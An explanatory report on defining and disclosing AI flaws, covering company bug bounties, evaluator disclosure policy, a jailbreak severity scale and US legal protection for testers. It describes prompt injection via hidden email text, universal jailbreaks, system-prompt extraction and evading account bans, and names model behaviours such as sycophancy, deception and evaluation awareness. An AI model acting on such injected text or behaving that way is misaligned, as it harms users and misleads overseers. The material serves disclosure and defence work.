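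The broader meaning of "incident" also makes the other terms overlap. If a policy violation is enough for an incident, then conditions that may lead to a violation may also lead to an incident. A flaw is roughly that: conditions that allow a policy violation. Read literally, the definitions make almost every flaw a hazard and a vulnerability as well.

### Flaws that include incidents

Longpre and colleagues call "flaw" the broadest of their four terms and say that it covers problems whether or not they have caused harm, so the form treats incident reports as one kind of flaw report. But they define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors and an incident as an event. Under those definitions, a chatbot's tendency to invent court decisions is a flaw, and the filing of a brief that cites them is an incident.

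A flaw that has caused harm is still a flaw, and whoever reports it should describe both the flaw and the harm. The opening question is worded correctly in this respect, since it is about whether the flaw has "caused" an incident. But report counts can mislead, because they depend on who files the reports. If 50 lawyers each report that the same chatbot invented a case for them, the database will have 50 incident reports about what may be one flaw. If one researcher reports the chatbot's general tendency to invent cases and mentions 50 court filings, the database will have one report covering the same facts.

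Some incidents also involve no flaw in the AI system. Suppose a man uses a translation program to translate a threatening letter into his victim's language. AI played a part in the harm, but the program translated the letter accurately, as it was supposed to. One could argue that the program should have refused, but that is debatable. The man may have broken the terms of use, but that would be a fault in his conduct rather than in the program. The case probably belongs in an incident database, but calling it a flaw would suggest that the developer has something to repair.

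Keeping separate but linked records of the flaw and each incident would avoid both problems. FLARE-AI already produces reports in a format that can link a system to its developer and version, so it should also be able to link incidents to a shared flaw. Recipients could then see that 50 complaints have a common cause, and could record the threatening letter without inventing a fault in the translator.

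### Accepting everything and sorting it afterward

The definitions matter less to FLARE-AI than to a court or a bounty program, because nobody loses anything if a report gets the wrong label at first. Longpre and colleagues argue that a system that accepts every kind of problem misses fewer real ones. The person who finds a problem is often badly placed to classify it. A user who notices that a chatbot has repeated someone's address may not know whether this is a privacy breach, a training error or the result of an attack. If a form accepts only vulnerabilities, that user may give up or send the report to the wrong place. With FLARE-AI, the user can say what happened and leave the classification to the form.

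A broad definition of a flaw creates more work for the organizations that receive the reports. Security researchers warned during the consultation that reports with only small differences in their prompts could flood the system. They suggested using software that compares the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact copies. The CVE Program was already struggling with duplicates and false alarms in 2026, even with its narrow definition. At DEF CON, a panel with a help desk and only one model to cover still sent back most of the reports it received. Longpre and colleagues have tested their form with researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up sorting.

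A broad form also does not change which reports recipients accept. FLARE-AI can prepare a hazard report about the biased ranking in B and suggest sending it to the developer, but a developer whose program covers only vulnerabilities can still decline it. The 2025 proposal also called for companies to widen their programs. Unless they do, FLARE-AI will mostly help people find the few organizations that already take such reports.

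CERT/CC is one of the organizations connected to the tool. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review the reports that reach them and, where warranted, coordinate disclosure among the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. A user's complaint about the email assistant in D could therefore reach the existing system for fixing software. CERT/CC would have to apply the CVE Program's definition to the jailbreak in C, whatever label FLARE-AI had given the report.

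FLARE-AI does not replace legally required reports. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a way for organizations to coordinate, not to comply with the law, and it does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. A company that learns through FLARE-AI that its system has seriously harmed someone would still have to decide whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident and, if so, report it separately.

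## How company bounty programs and one evaluator sort reports

FLARE-AI can send a developer a report about any kind of problem, but the developer applies its own rules to it. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all run public bounty programs with similar rules. The programs pay for weaknesses that let an outsider steal data or misuse someone else's access, but seldom for false or objectionable text that a model writes. Each company sends complaints about such text to a different place. The table shows the usual destination for four kinds of report.

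| Report | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Feedback buttons in the product | Unpaid report of "AI derived harm" | Outside both public bounties; private bounties for some biological risks | Email, or a special program for certain weapons and hacking risks |
| Prompt injection | Paid bounty if it causes a harmful action or a data leak | Paid bounty if it affects another user's security | Paid safety bounty if it works at least half the time | Not mentioned; paid bounty if the fault is in Anthropic's code |
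| Biased output | Feedback buttons | Unpaid report of "AI derived harm" | Not listed; case by case | Email |
| Wrong answers | Feedback buttons | Usually unpaid | Not listed; case by case | Outside the security bounty; email if there is a safety concern |

### Microsoft's rules and the four examples

Microsoft's rules are detailed enough to classify all four examples. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker can do with it. The rating is "critical" if the attacker can take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to do something first, such as click a link. The *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $8,000 for a critical prompt injection and up to $4,000 for an important one. Code injection, an older kind of attack, can earn $30,000.

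Microsoft handles "content-related issues" separately. These include hate speech, unequal treatment of demographic groups, and weapons information not readily available to the public. Staff decide only whether an issue is in scope for investigation and do not rate its severity. These issues typically earn no bounty, although researchers can submit them through the same portal as vulnerabilities.

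If the email assistant in example D were part of Copilot, the leak would be a vulnerability. The top reward would be $8,000 if the assistant acted on the hidden text by itself, and $4,000 if the user had to click on something first.

The jailbreak in C would be a content-related issue. Microsoft lists "malicious uses" as a category, particularly for instructions that are hard to find elsewhere. The jailbreak would probably earn no bounty, because Microsoft typically doesn't pay for prompt attacks that have no security impact on users other than the attacker. This test doesn't cover harm to people who don't use Copilot, who could be injured by a weapon it helped to build.

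The biased ranking in B fits the "fairness" category, so Microsoft might investigate it without paying. The invented court decisions in A are harder to place, because the category for false information covers content "created with the intent to deceive", and a chatbot that makes up a decision has no such intent. Microsoft also lists inaccurate content among the issues that usually earn nothing in a related program for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The categories are not exhaustive, so Microsoft could still investigate a report about invented decisions, but A, the only real example of the four, has the weakest claim to investigation.

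Microsoft and the CVE Program also differ in some cases on what counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft does not count extracting a model's hidden instructions as one, but VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to such a leak in the REMS chat assistant.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI (2026) introduced a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. The first item on its list is third-party prompt injection, in which text from an outsider hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. Example D therefore belongs in OpenAI's safety program, though Microsoft would treat it as a security matter.

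The payment for a report can depend heavily on which program handles it. The safety program offered up to $7,500 at its launch, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In November, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, as Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. OpenAI's teams can move a report between the safety and security programs, so researchers can't be sure which one their report will end up in.

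A prompt injection must also work at least 50 percent of the time. This gives testers a clear target, but they can misjudge whether an attack meets it if they test it only a few times. An attack that works 40 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries. In 100 tries, its chance of succeeding at least 50 times is less than 3 percent.

The threshold is a better guide to which reports OpenAI can easily reproduce than to which attacks are dangerous. An attack that works once in ten tries falls far below it, but if a criminal sent that attack to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, about 1,000 of them could lose private messages.

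OpenAI's safety program does not cover jailbreaks. Its two examples are mild, a model using rude language or repeating information that anyone can find with a search engine, but OpenAI sends serious jailbreaks elsewhere too. It periodically runs private bounties for particular kinds of harm. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for instance, applicants looked for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

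OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tester could easily show that invented citations harm lawyers, but would struggle to name a discrete step that would stop a model from inventing them. Correcting the biased ranking in B might similarly require collecting new data and retraining the model. The remediation requirement makes sense for a team that has to act on each report, but it excludes many of the problems that led researchers to propose the term "flaw".

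### Google's and Anthropic's channels

Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, probably pays for a prompt injection only if it leads to a theft or a harmful action. That would explain why press accounts of the program seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. But according to Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's examples of qualifying bugs include a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. Longpre and colleagues also found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack.

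On this reading, example D would qualify. The top base reward is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Content problems such as hallucinations, including the invented cases in example A, earn no reward, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Google prefers to receive complaints about content through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two safety researchers, tried this for *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they could not describe a jailbreak method that would produce hundreds more. They also got no acknowledgment and could not track their report.

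Anthropic limits its security bounty to its infrastructure and code. Its policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting safety problems. Anthropic's page about its voluntary commitments gives a different address for the same purpose. The bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a report like example D would probably qualify only if the tester could trace the leak to a fault in the software around the model.

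Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. The DEF CON bounties rewarded documentation changes too, but those could concern any part of the model's behavior.

Two other programs at Anthropic accept jailbreaks, with different rules on secrecy. One covers jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must be accepted into it and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they can't reveal even a fixed jailbreak without Anthropic's consent. The other, which Anthropic started in mid-2026, covers jailbreaks that get hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report, tell other affected companies and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

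The type of harm thus determines how much the public can learn about a jailbreak. Biological weapons may justify more secrecy than hacking does, including withholding the prompts and answers, but they are not a good reason to hide indefinitely that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a waiting period has ended.

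Serious findings reported by email may also go without a human reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of another developer, SpaceXAI, to report a universal jailbreak, which is one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but the only response was automatic.

A company may decline to pay for a finding that clearly counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for weaknesses that are already public, or for patterns of weakness that it is working to fix as a group. Anthropic is reworking how its programming tool, Claude Code, asks permission to run commands, and it will probably close reports as duplicates if that work would fix them. These rules prevent a company from paying repeatedly for the same fault. But they also reduce the reward for studying what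 Cattell and colleagues call design failures, because those are usually well known and take a long time to fix.

### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds problems in other organizations' models and has to decide whom to tell first. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. Requirement 5.4 of that standard requires evaluators to publish and apply a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in independent evaluations. Transluce's policy uses "vulnerability" broadly and divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

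A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Most threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability qualify. A small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards also qualify, such as universal jailbreaks and severe failures involving cyberattacks or biological weapons.

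Most problems with model behavior are behavioral flaws. Transluce's examples include hate speech, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that someone is testing it.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will normally publish within 60 days of notifying the developer, which is less than the 90 days common for software. The two can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. In its bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before they disclose anything, and sets no deadline.

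For behavioral flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime.

### When secrecy helps

A waiting period is useful if the developer can finish a repair before attackers learn of the weakness. In example D, the developer could make the assistant ask for approval before it sends mail to a stranger. Publishing the hidden text a month earlier would mostly help people who wanted to copy the attack.

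Suppose instead that a chatbot tends to agree with users who want to stop taking their medication. It does this in ordinary conversations, without any attacker or special technique. While the problem stays secret, people keep using the chatbot without knowing the risk. Once Transluce publishes the problem, they can choose another product or be more careful, and the developer has a stronger reason to act.

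This argument for publicity assumes the people at risk have a choice. If every major chatbot has the same tendency, users can't switch to a better one, though a warning may still help them. In example B, employers choose the ranking model, but job applicants bear the consequences. Publication would help the applicants only if employers responded to it or the applicants had grounds for a complaint.

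Transluce's rules also let it skip advance notice if a developer has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy that protects them. It may keep some of its attack prompts private even after publication, because a developer could otherwise block those exact prompts and appear to have solved the whole problem.

### Agreement and fixability as criteria

The first condition keeps disputes about values out of the security category. For example, people disagree about what counts as hate speech, and a developer may reasonably reject an evaluator's definition. Transluce doesn't specify who has to agree, so in practice it decides for itself. That matters less here than it would in a court or a bounty program, because a mistake mainly affects when the developer and the public hear about the problem.

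Agreement that a behavior is bad is not enough to make it a security problem. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioral flaw, although hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that did it. If the chatbot itself does the grooming, no malicious user is exploiting the chatbot, so the case fails the second condition. Parents also have an urgent reason to know about the behavior.

The third condition causes more trouble. Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to give expert help with biological weapons, and nobody knows how to stop it. The finding meets the first two conditions but fails the third, so the definition, read literally, makes it a behavioral flaw, like flattery. Yet Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability.

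Transluce would probably still keep the dangerous details private, because it makes an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when the flaw is in an open-weight model or is otherwise infeasible to patch. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy, so a later fix does not reach everyone. The exception leads to a sensible result, but the label is misleading, because someone who used Transluce's count of security vulnerabilities to judge how dangerous a model was could miss the most serious finding.

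A better definition of a security vulnerability would not depend on whether the problem can be fixed. A severe jailbreak would then count as one even if no one could fix it. The prospect of a fix would affect only when to publish, which is how Transluce already treats behavioral flaws.

A "fix" may also be incomplete. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the U.S. standards agency NIST published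 a proof the same month that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

Many jailbreaks of a company's hosted models are therefore fixable if a fix only has to block the reported technique, but none are if it has to prevent jailbreaks altogether. Transluce's phrase "specific technical fix" suggests that blocking the technique is enough.

Even using that meaning, experts disagree about how long fixes take. Google has said it keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty because such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This disagreement could affect who hears first under Transluce's policy, because a company that insists jailbreaks of its models have no quick fix weakens its own case for advance notice.

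Under Transluce's policy, the email leak in D is clearly a security vulnerability. The jailbreak in C is one if the developer can block it and it either is universal or gives serious help with something like a cyberattack. An ordinary jailbreak is a behavioral flaw, as is the biased ranking in B. The invented court decisions in A would be a behavioral flaw too, since they make a model unreliable, but the policy covers only novel findings and chatbots are already known to invent cases.

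### Scoring jailbreaks by severity

Another approach is to measure how dangerous a jailbreak is without first deciding whether it counts as a vulnerability. Software security has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Anthropic proposed an equivalent for jailbreaks after a dispute about Claude Fable 5.

Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of these findings, the U.S. government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic argued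 that governments and developers needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below it. Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
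- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it for a jailbreak that works only once but reveals a serious unknown weakness in widely used software.

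Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Bounty rules already contain a rough version of this test. Google's 2023 rules excluded harmful answers that were already available online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return easily searchable information, and Microsoft considers how easily people could find the content elsewhere. A scale allows for degrees instead of a yes-or-no decision, so a company can respond to a moderately dangerous jailbreak without treating it as an emergency.

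The scale also handles unfixable jailbreaks better than Transluce's definition does. The lack of a near-term fix is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising the level, whereas Transluce's policy takes the jailbreak out of the security category. Anthropic is rating how dangerous the jailbreak is, and one that nobody can fix is more dangerous. Transluce is deciding whether to give the developer 60 days to fix it, which is less useful when nobody can.

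But a scale like this can't replace sorting reports by kind, because it measures only what an attacker gains. The invented court decisions in A and the biased ranking in B give an attacker no new capability, so both would score zero however many people they harmed. Someone has to recognize that a report is about a jailbreak before applying the scale, and reports about bias or reliability would need different scales.

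The draft also doesn't account for where a company uses the model. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS base scores have a similar weakness, because they don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected machine is exposed to them. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on these scores and now uses a decision method that includes such factors.

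0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty, already uses its own CVSS-like scoring system to sort hundreds of submissions a month. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks in November 2026.

A developer has an obvious interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own models, so who assigns the scores matters as much as how the scale works. Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but just after it had defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could do the same things. Capability gain, the score that can end the assessment at zero, reflects that defense. The criterion is still sound, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm, but someone other than the developer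 should be able to check the comparison with those tools. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

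## The 2024 US copyright ruling on AI research

Researchers who test a system without the company's permission risk a lawsuit or even prosecution. U.S. law protects them more clearly when they look for security weaknesses than when they look for bias. In 2024, researchers asked the federal government for similar protection when they test AI for bias and other harmful output. The government refused, mainly because it thought the copyright law they were worried about did not forbid the tests.

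### The ban on breaking digital locks

That law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, generally makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Copyright covers most software, so the ban can apply to someone who breaks the encryption on a device to examine its code, even if they never make an illegal copy.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a type of work over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024).

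Security researchers have had an exemption since 2015, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* recounts. It covers people who access a program solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". They must avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. They must also have lawfully acquired the device that runs the program, or have permission from its owner or operator. Someone testing a chatbot on a company's servers hasn't acquired those servers, so they would need the company's permission. The exemption doesn't define "security flaw" and gives no protection from other laws.

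### What the researchers asked for

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy asked the Office to include research on other harmful output. Weiss agreed that the exemption should cover "copyright infringement, synthetic content, sexual imagery, and other non-security harms". The supporters came to call research on all of these harms "trustworthiness research".

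A group of academics joined them, including Longpre, who later worked on the 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) and these academics argued in a joint letter that the lack of clear legal protection was probably discouraging good-faith research.

The opponents included trade groups for films, music, video games and apps. Two organizations that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that the exemption would extend to any disc player with AI in it. Opponents also complained that the researchers had not identified which digital locks they needed to break. They thought the real obstacle was companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to change.

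The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the research in a letter quoted by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult. The section wrote that research into bias could play a "similar, critical, role" to security research. It warned that the existing exemption might not be broad enough for research outside security, and asked the Copyright Office to consider how to cover such research.

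### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Copyright Office called trustworthiness research valuable and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. It limited its analysis to generative AI that companies run on their own servers, because the researchers' evidence was about those services. But it recommended against an exemption, for two reasons.

One was that an exemption would not remove the obstacles the researchers described. A company that dislikes a test can suspend the tester's account even if copyright law allows the test. For example, one team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks, partly because Baidu suspended the team's accounts after repeated attempts. The team did not say that Section 1201 had deterred it, and an exemption would not have restored the accounts.

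The other reason was that the tests probably did not involve circumvention at all. The researchers had described three kinds of barrier:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why this probably isn't circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban | The new login is valid, so nobody has bypassed the login system |
| Limit on the rate of requests | Wait longer between requests or change IP addresses | Users stay within the limit by slowing down, not by supplying a password or key |
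| Safeguards against harmful output | Write a jailbreak prompt | The system processes it like any other prompt |

Under Section 1201, a measure controls access only if people ordinarily need to apply some information or process, such as a password, to get in. The Copyright Office found that AI safeguards don't work this way, since an almost infinite variety of prompts gets through them. The example closest to traditional circumvention was a jailbreak that adds seemingly random text to a prompt, but the Office thought even this might not bypass the safeguards any more than a cleverly worded prompt does. Hacking into a login system could still violate the law.

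The researchers also failed to show that Section 1201 had stopped anyone. Reid Southen, who was studying plagiarism by the image generator Midjourney, lost his account and opened two more to finish the project. Midjourney banned those too, but the Office found no evidence that the company had threatened him with a claim under Section 1201. The Office worried that an exemption could imply that any test it didn't mention was illegal.

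The Librarian accepted the recommendation, and the rule took effect on 28 October 2024. In the Federal Register, the Librarian called Section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" and urged Congress to consider the matter.

### Whether bias can be a security flaw

NTIA agreed that opening new accounts and avoiding rate limits were not circumvention, but it thought some jailbreaks were. Its example was a model trained not to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its operator. Copyright could protect those instructions, so using a jailbreak to extract them would bypass an access control on a protected work. The Copyright Office disagreed, at least on the evidence it had.

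If NTIA is right, the AI test most likely to break this law is one that extracts secrets. Such a test is much closer to ordinary security research than a test for bias is. For example, a leak of secrets from the REMS chat assistant received a CVE number.

NTIA also suggested that if the Copyright Office would not create a new exemption, it could interpret the existing one to cover some trustworthiness research. On one reading, NTIA argued, bias or harmful output might be a "security flaw or vulnerability", because correcting it would improve the system's "security or safety". This reading is far broader than the CVE Program's definition and would make the biased ranking in example B a security flaw.

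The Copyright Office declined to expand the existing exemption, without deciding whether bias can be a security flaw. Nobody had formally asked for the expansion, and the Office wasn't sure the evidence would support it. The requirement to own the device or have permission would also have excluded most of the tests the researchers had in mind.

### How commentators read the decision

Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, welcomed the decision, telling Security Magazine that good-faith researchers could now use the techniques the Office had discussed "without fear of reprisal under DMCA". HackerOne wrote that the decision gave some clarity but not the full legal protection it had asked for.

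Ellis's reading is roughly right for ordinary jailbreak prompts but too confident. The Copyright Office said only that Section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the conduct described to it, and a court could disagree. The Office also didn't analyze AI that runs on a customer's own device.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research whose purpose isn't security. Suppose a researcher buys a doorbell camera that contains an encrypted face recognition model. The exemption allows the researcher to decrypt the model to test whether a burglar could fool it. Decrypting the same model to test whether it misidentifies Black visitors more often is probably not exempt.

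### The Justice Department's policy on hacking charges

Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to go beyond the access one has. In May 2022, the Department of Justice for the first time directed prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research.

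The policy is in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. It uses a definition of good-faith research that the Copyright Office recommended in 2021. As in the copyright exemption, the research must concern a "security flaw or vulnerability" and avoid harm. The department's version explicitly includes research that makes online services safer and doesn't require the researcher to own the device or have permission. Looking for security holes to extort a company does not count as good faith.

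Testing for bias does not fit this definition well. The department says it enforces the act to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a model can be biased without compromising any of them.

Another part of the policy is more useful to people who test for bias. The department will not bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms of service. One of its examples is "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites", a common way to test for discrimination. NTIA also cites *Sandvig v. Barr*, a 2020 case in which researchers planned to give employment websites false information to test for racial and gender discrimination. The court concluded that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service was not a crime under the act.

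The policy guides federal prosecutors but gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and it does not stop companies from filing civil suits. If a company withdraws its permission by sending someone an unambiguous order to stop, the department treats that person's access as unauthorized once they have received and understood the order.

### Testing the biased ranking and the email assistant

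Suppose the tester in example B opens an ordinary account with the company that offers the ranking model and submits invented job applications. The tester breaks no digital lock, so Section 1201 is very unlikely to apply. The company's terms may forbid false information, but under the 2022 policy, breaking those terms is not enough for a criminal charge.

For example D, a careful tester would set up two email accounts, connect the assistant to one and send the hidden text from the other. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, the hidden text is probably just another prompt. The tester also has permission to use both accounts. But a tester who tried the attack on a stranger's mailbox would be reading someone else's private mail and could not claim to be avoiding harm.

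Both tests are therefore probably legal at first. But if the companies order the testers to stop and they continue, the tester in D could still rely on the policy for good-faith security research, because a leak of private mail is plainly a security flaw. The tester in B would have to persuade a prosecutor that an unfair ranking is also a security flaw. Yet B may be the more important test to protect, since job applicants have no easy way to check the company's claims about its model.

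### Safe harbors from companies

Companies can also protect researchers with safe-harbor promises, as the 2025 proposal for flaw reporting urged. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

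Some company promises still cover only security. IBM (2025) protects testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which is nearly the same wording as the Justice Department's. A researcher who tests an IBM model for bias cannot be sure that the promise applies.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for organizations to use. HackerOne now offers two statements on its *Safe Harbor* page, one for traditional security research and one for research on AI systems. According to CyberScoop, the AI framework also covers AI safety and research on unintended behavior and output. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's policy.

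A company's promise can change a researcher's legal position because both laws depend heavily on permission. A researcher authorized to test a company's system is not accessing it without authorization, and circumvention under Section 1201 means getting past a technological measure without the copyright owner's authority. A company can also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, a protection that no copyright exemption could provide. But a promise binds only the company that makes it, and a company has less reason to make one the more it has to hide.

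### Whether flaw research needs its own legal protection

The argument against a new law is that existing laws seldom apply to this research. The Copyright Office noted that researchers had published many studies of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard without apparent trouble. Nobody gave the Office a specific example of research that Section 1201 had stopped.

Supporters of a new law can reply that researchers rarely leave a record of studies they decide not to do. NTIA gave more weight than the Copyright Office did to academics who said legal uncertainty had discouraged them. It also pointed out that breaking a user agreement may carry a much lower penalty than violating Section 1201. A graduate student without a lawyer may not want to rely on an official's view that a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed.

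For chatbots on company servers, the Copyright Office has the better argument, because companies could still suspend accounts even with a new exemption. Supporters of the exemption have a stronger case when a model is encrypted on a device, or when a company has ordered a tester to stop. In those cases, researchers looking for security weaknesses have protection that people testing for bias may lack.

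In January 2026, HackerOne still described the law on AI testing as ambiguous. Recent state laws on AI incidents cover what developers must report, which is a different question. The 2024 exemptions last until October 2027, and the Copyright Office invited AI researchers to take part in the next round if they can show that Section 1201 hinders their work. A researcher who abandoned a bias study because it required breaking a device's encryption could supply the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024.

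## How the OECD and incident databases define an AI incident

People who record AI incidents usually start from something that has gone wrong and ask whether an AI system played a part, whereas testers look for flaws before anybody gets hurt. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025.

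### The OECD's two definitions

In its May 2024 paper, the OECD defined an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads "directly or indirectly" to at least one of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
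- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is nearly the same, except that the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

The OECD interprets these categories of harm broadly. It counts psychological harm as harm to health, and financial losses and damage to a company's reputation as harm to property. Damage to a person's reputation falls under violations of rights, as do hate speech and disinformation. But an incident must involve some harm, whereas Longpre and colleagues also count policy violations that hurt nobody.

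The word "circumstance" means that an incident doesn't have to be a single event. For example, if an employer uses a biased model to rank job applicants for a year, the incident has no single date because the practice violates applicants' rights throughout the year.

An AI system can be involved in an incident without malfunctioning, because "use" includes accidental and deliberate misuse. The definition also covers "development", so it includes harm that occurs before anyone uses the system. The OECD's example is training a model on proprietary material, which could infringe copyright.

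The OECD classes near misses as hazards. It adds that hazards can include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, as well as AI models in general. A hospital's plan to let a chatbot set doses without supervision could therefore be a hazard, even if the same chatbot is safe for writing letters.

### What the OECD has added since 2024

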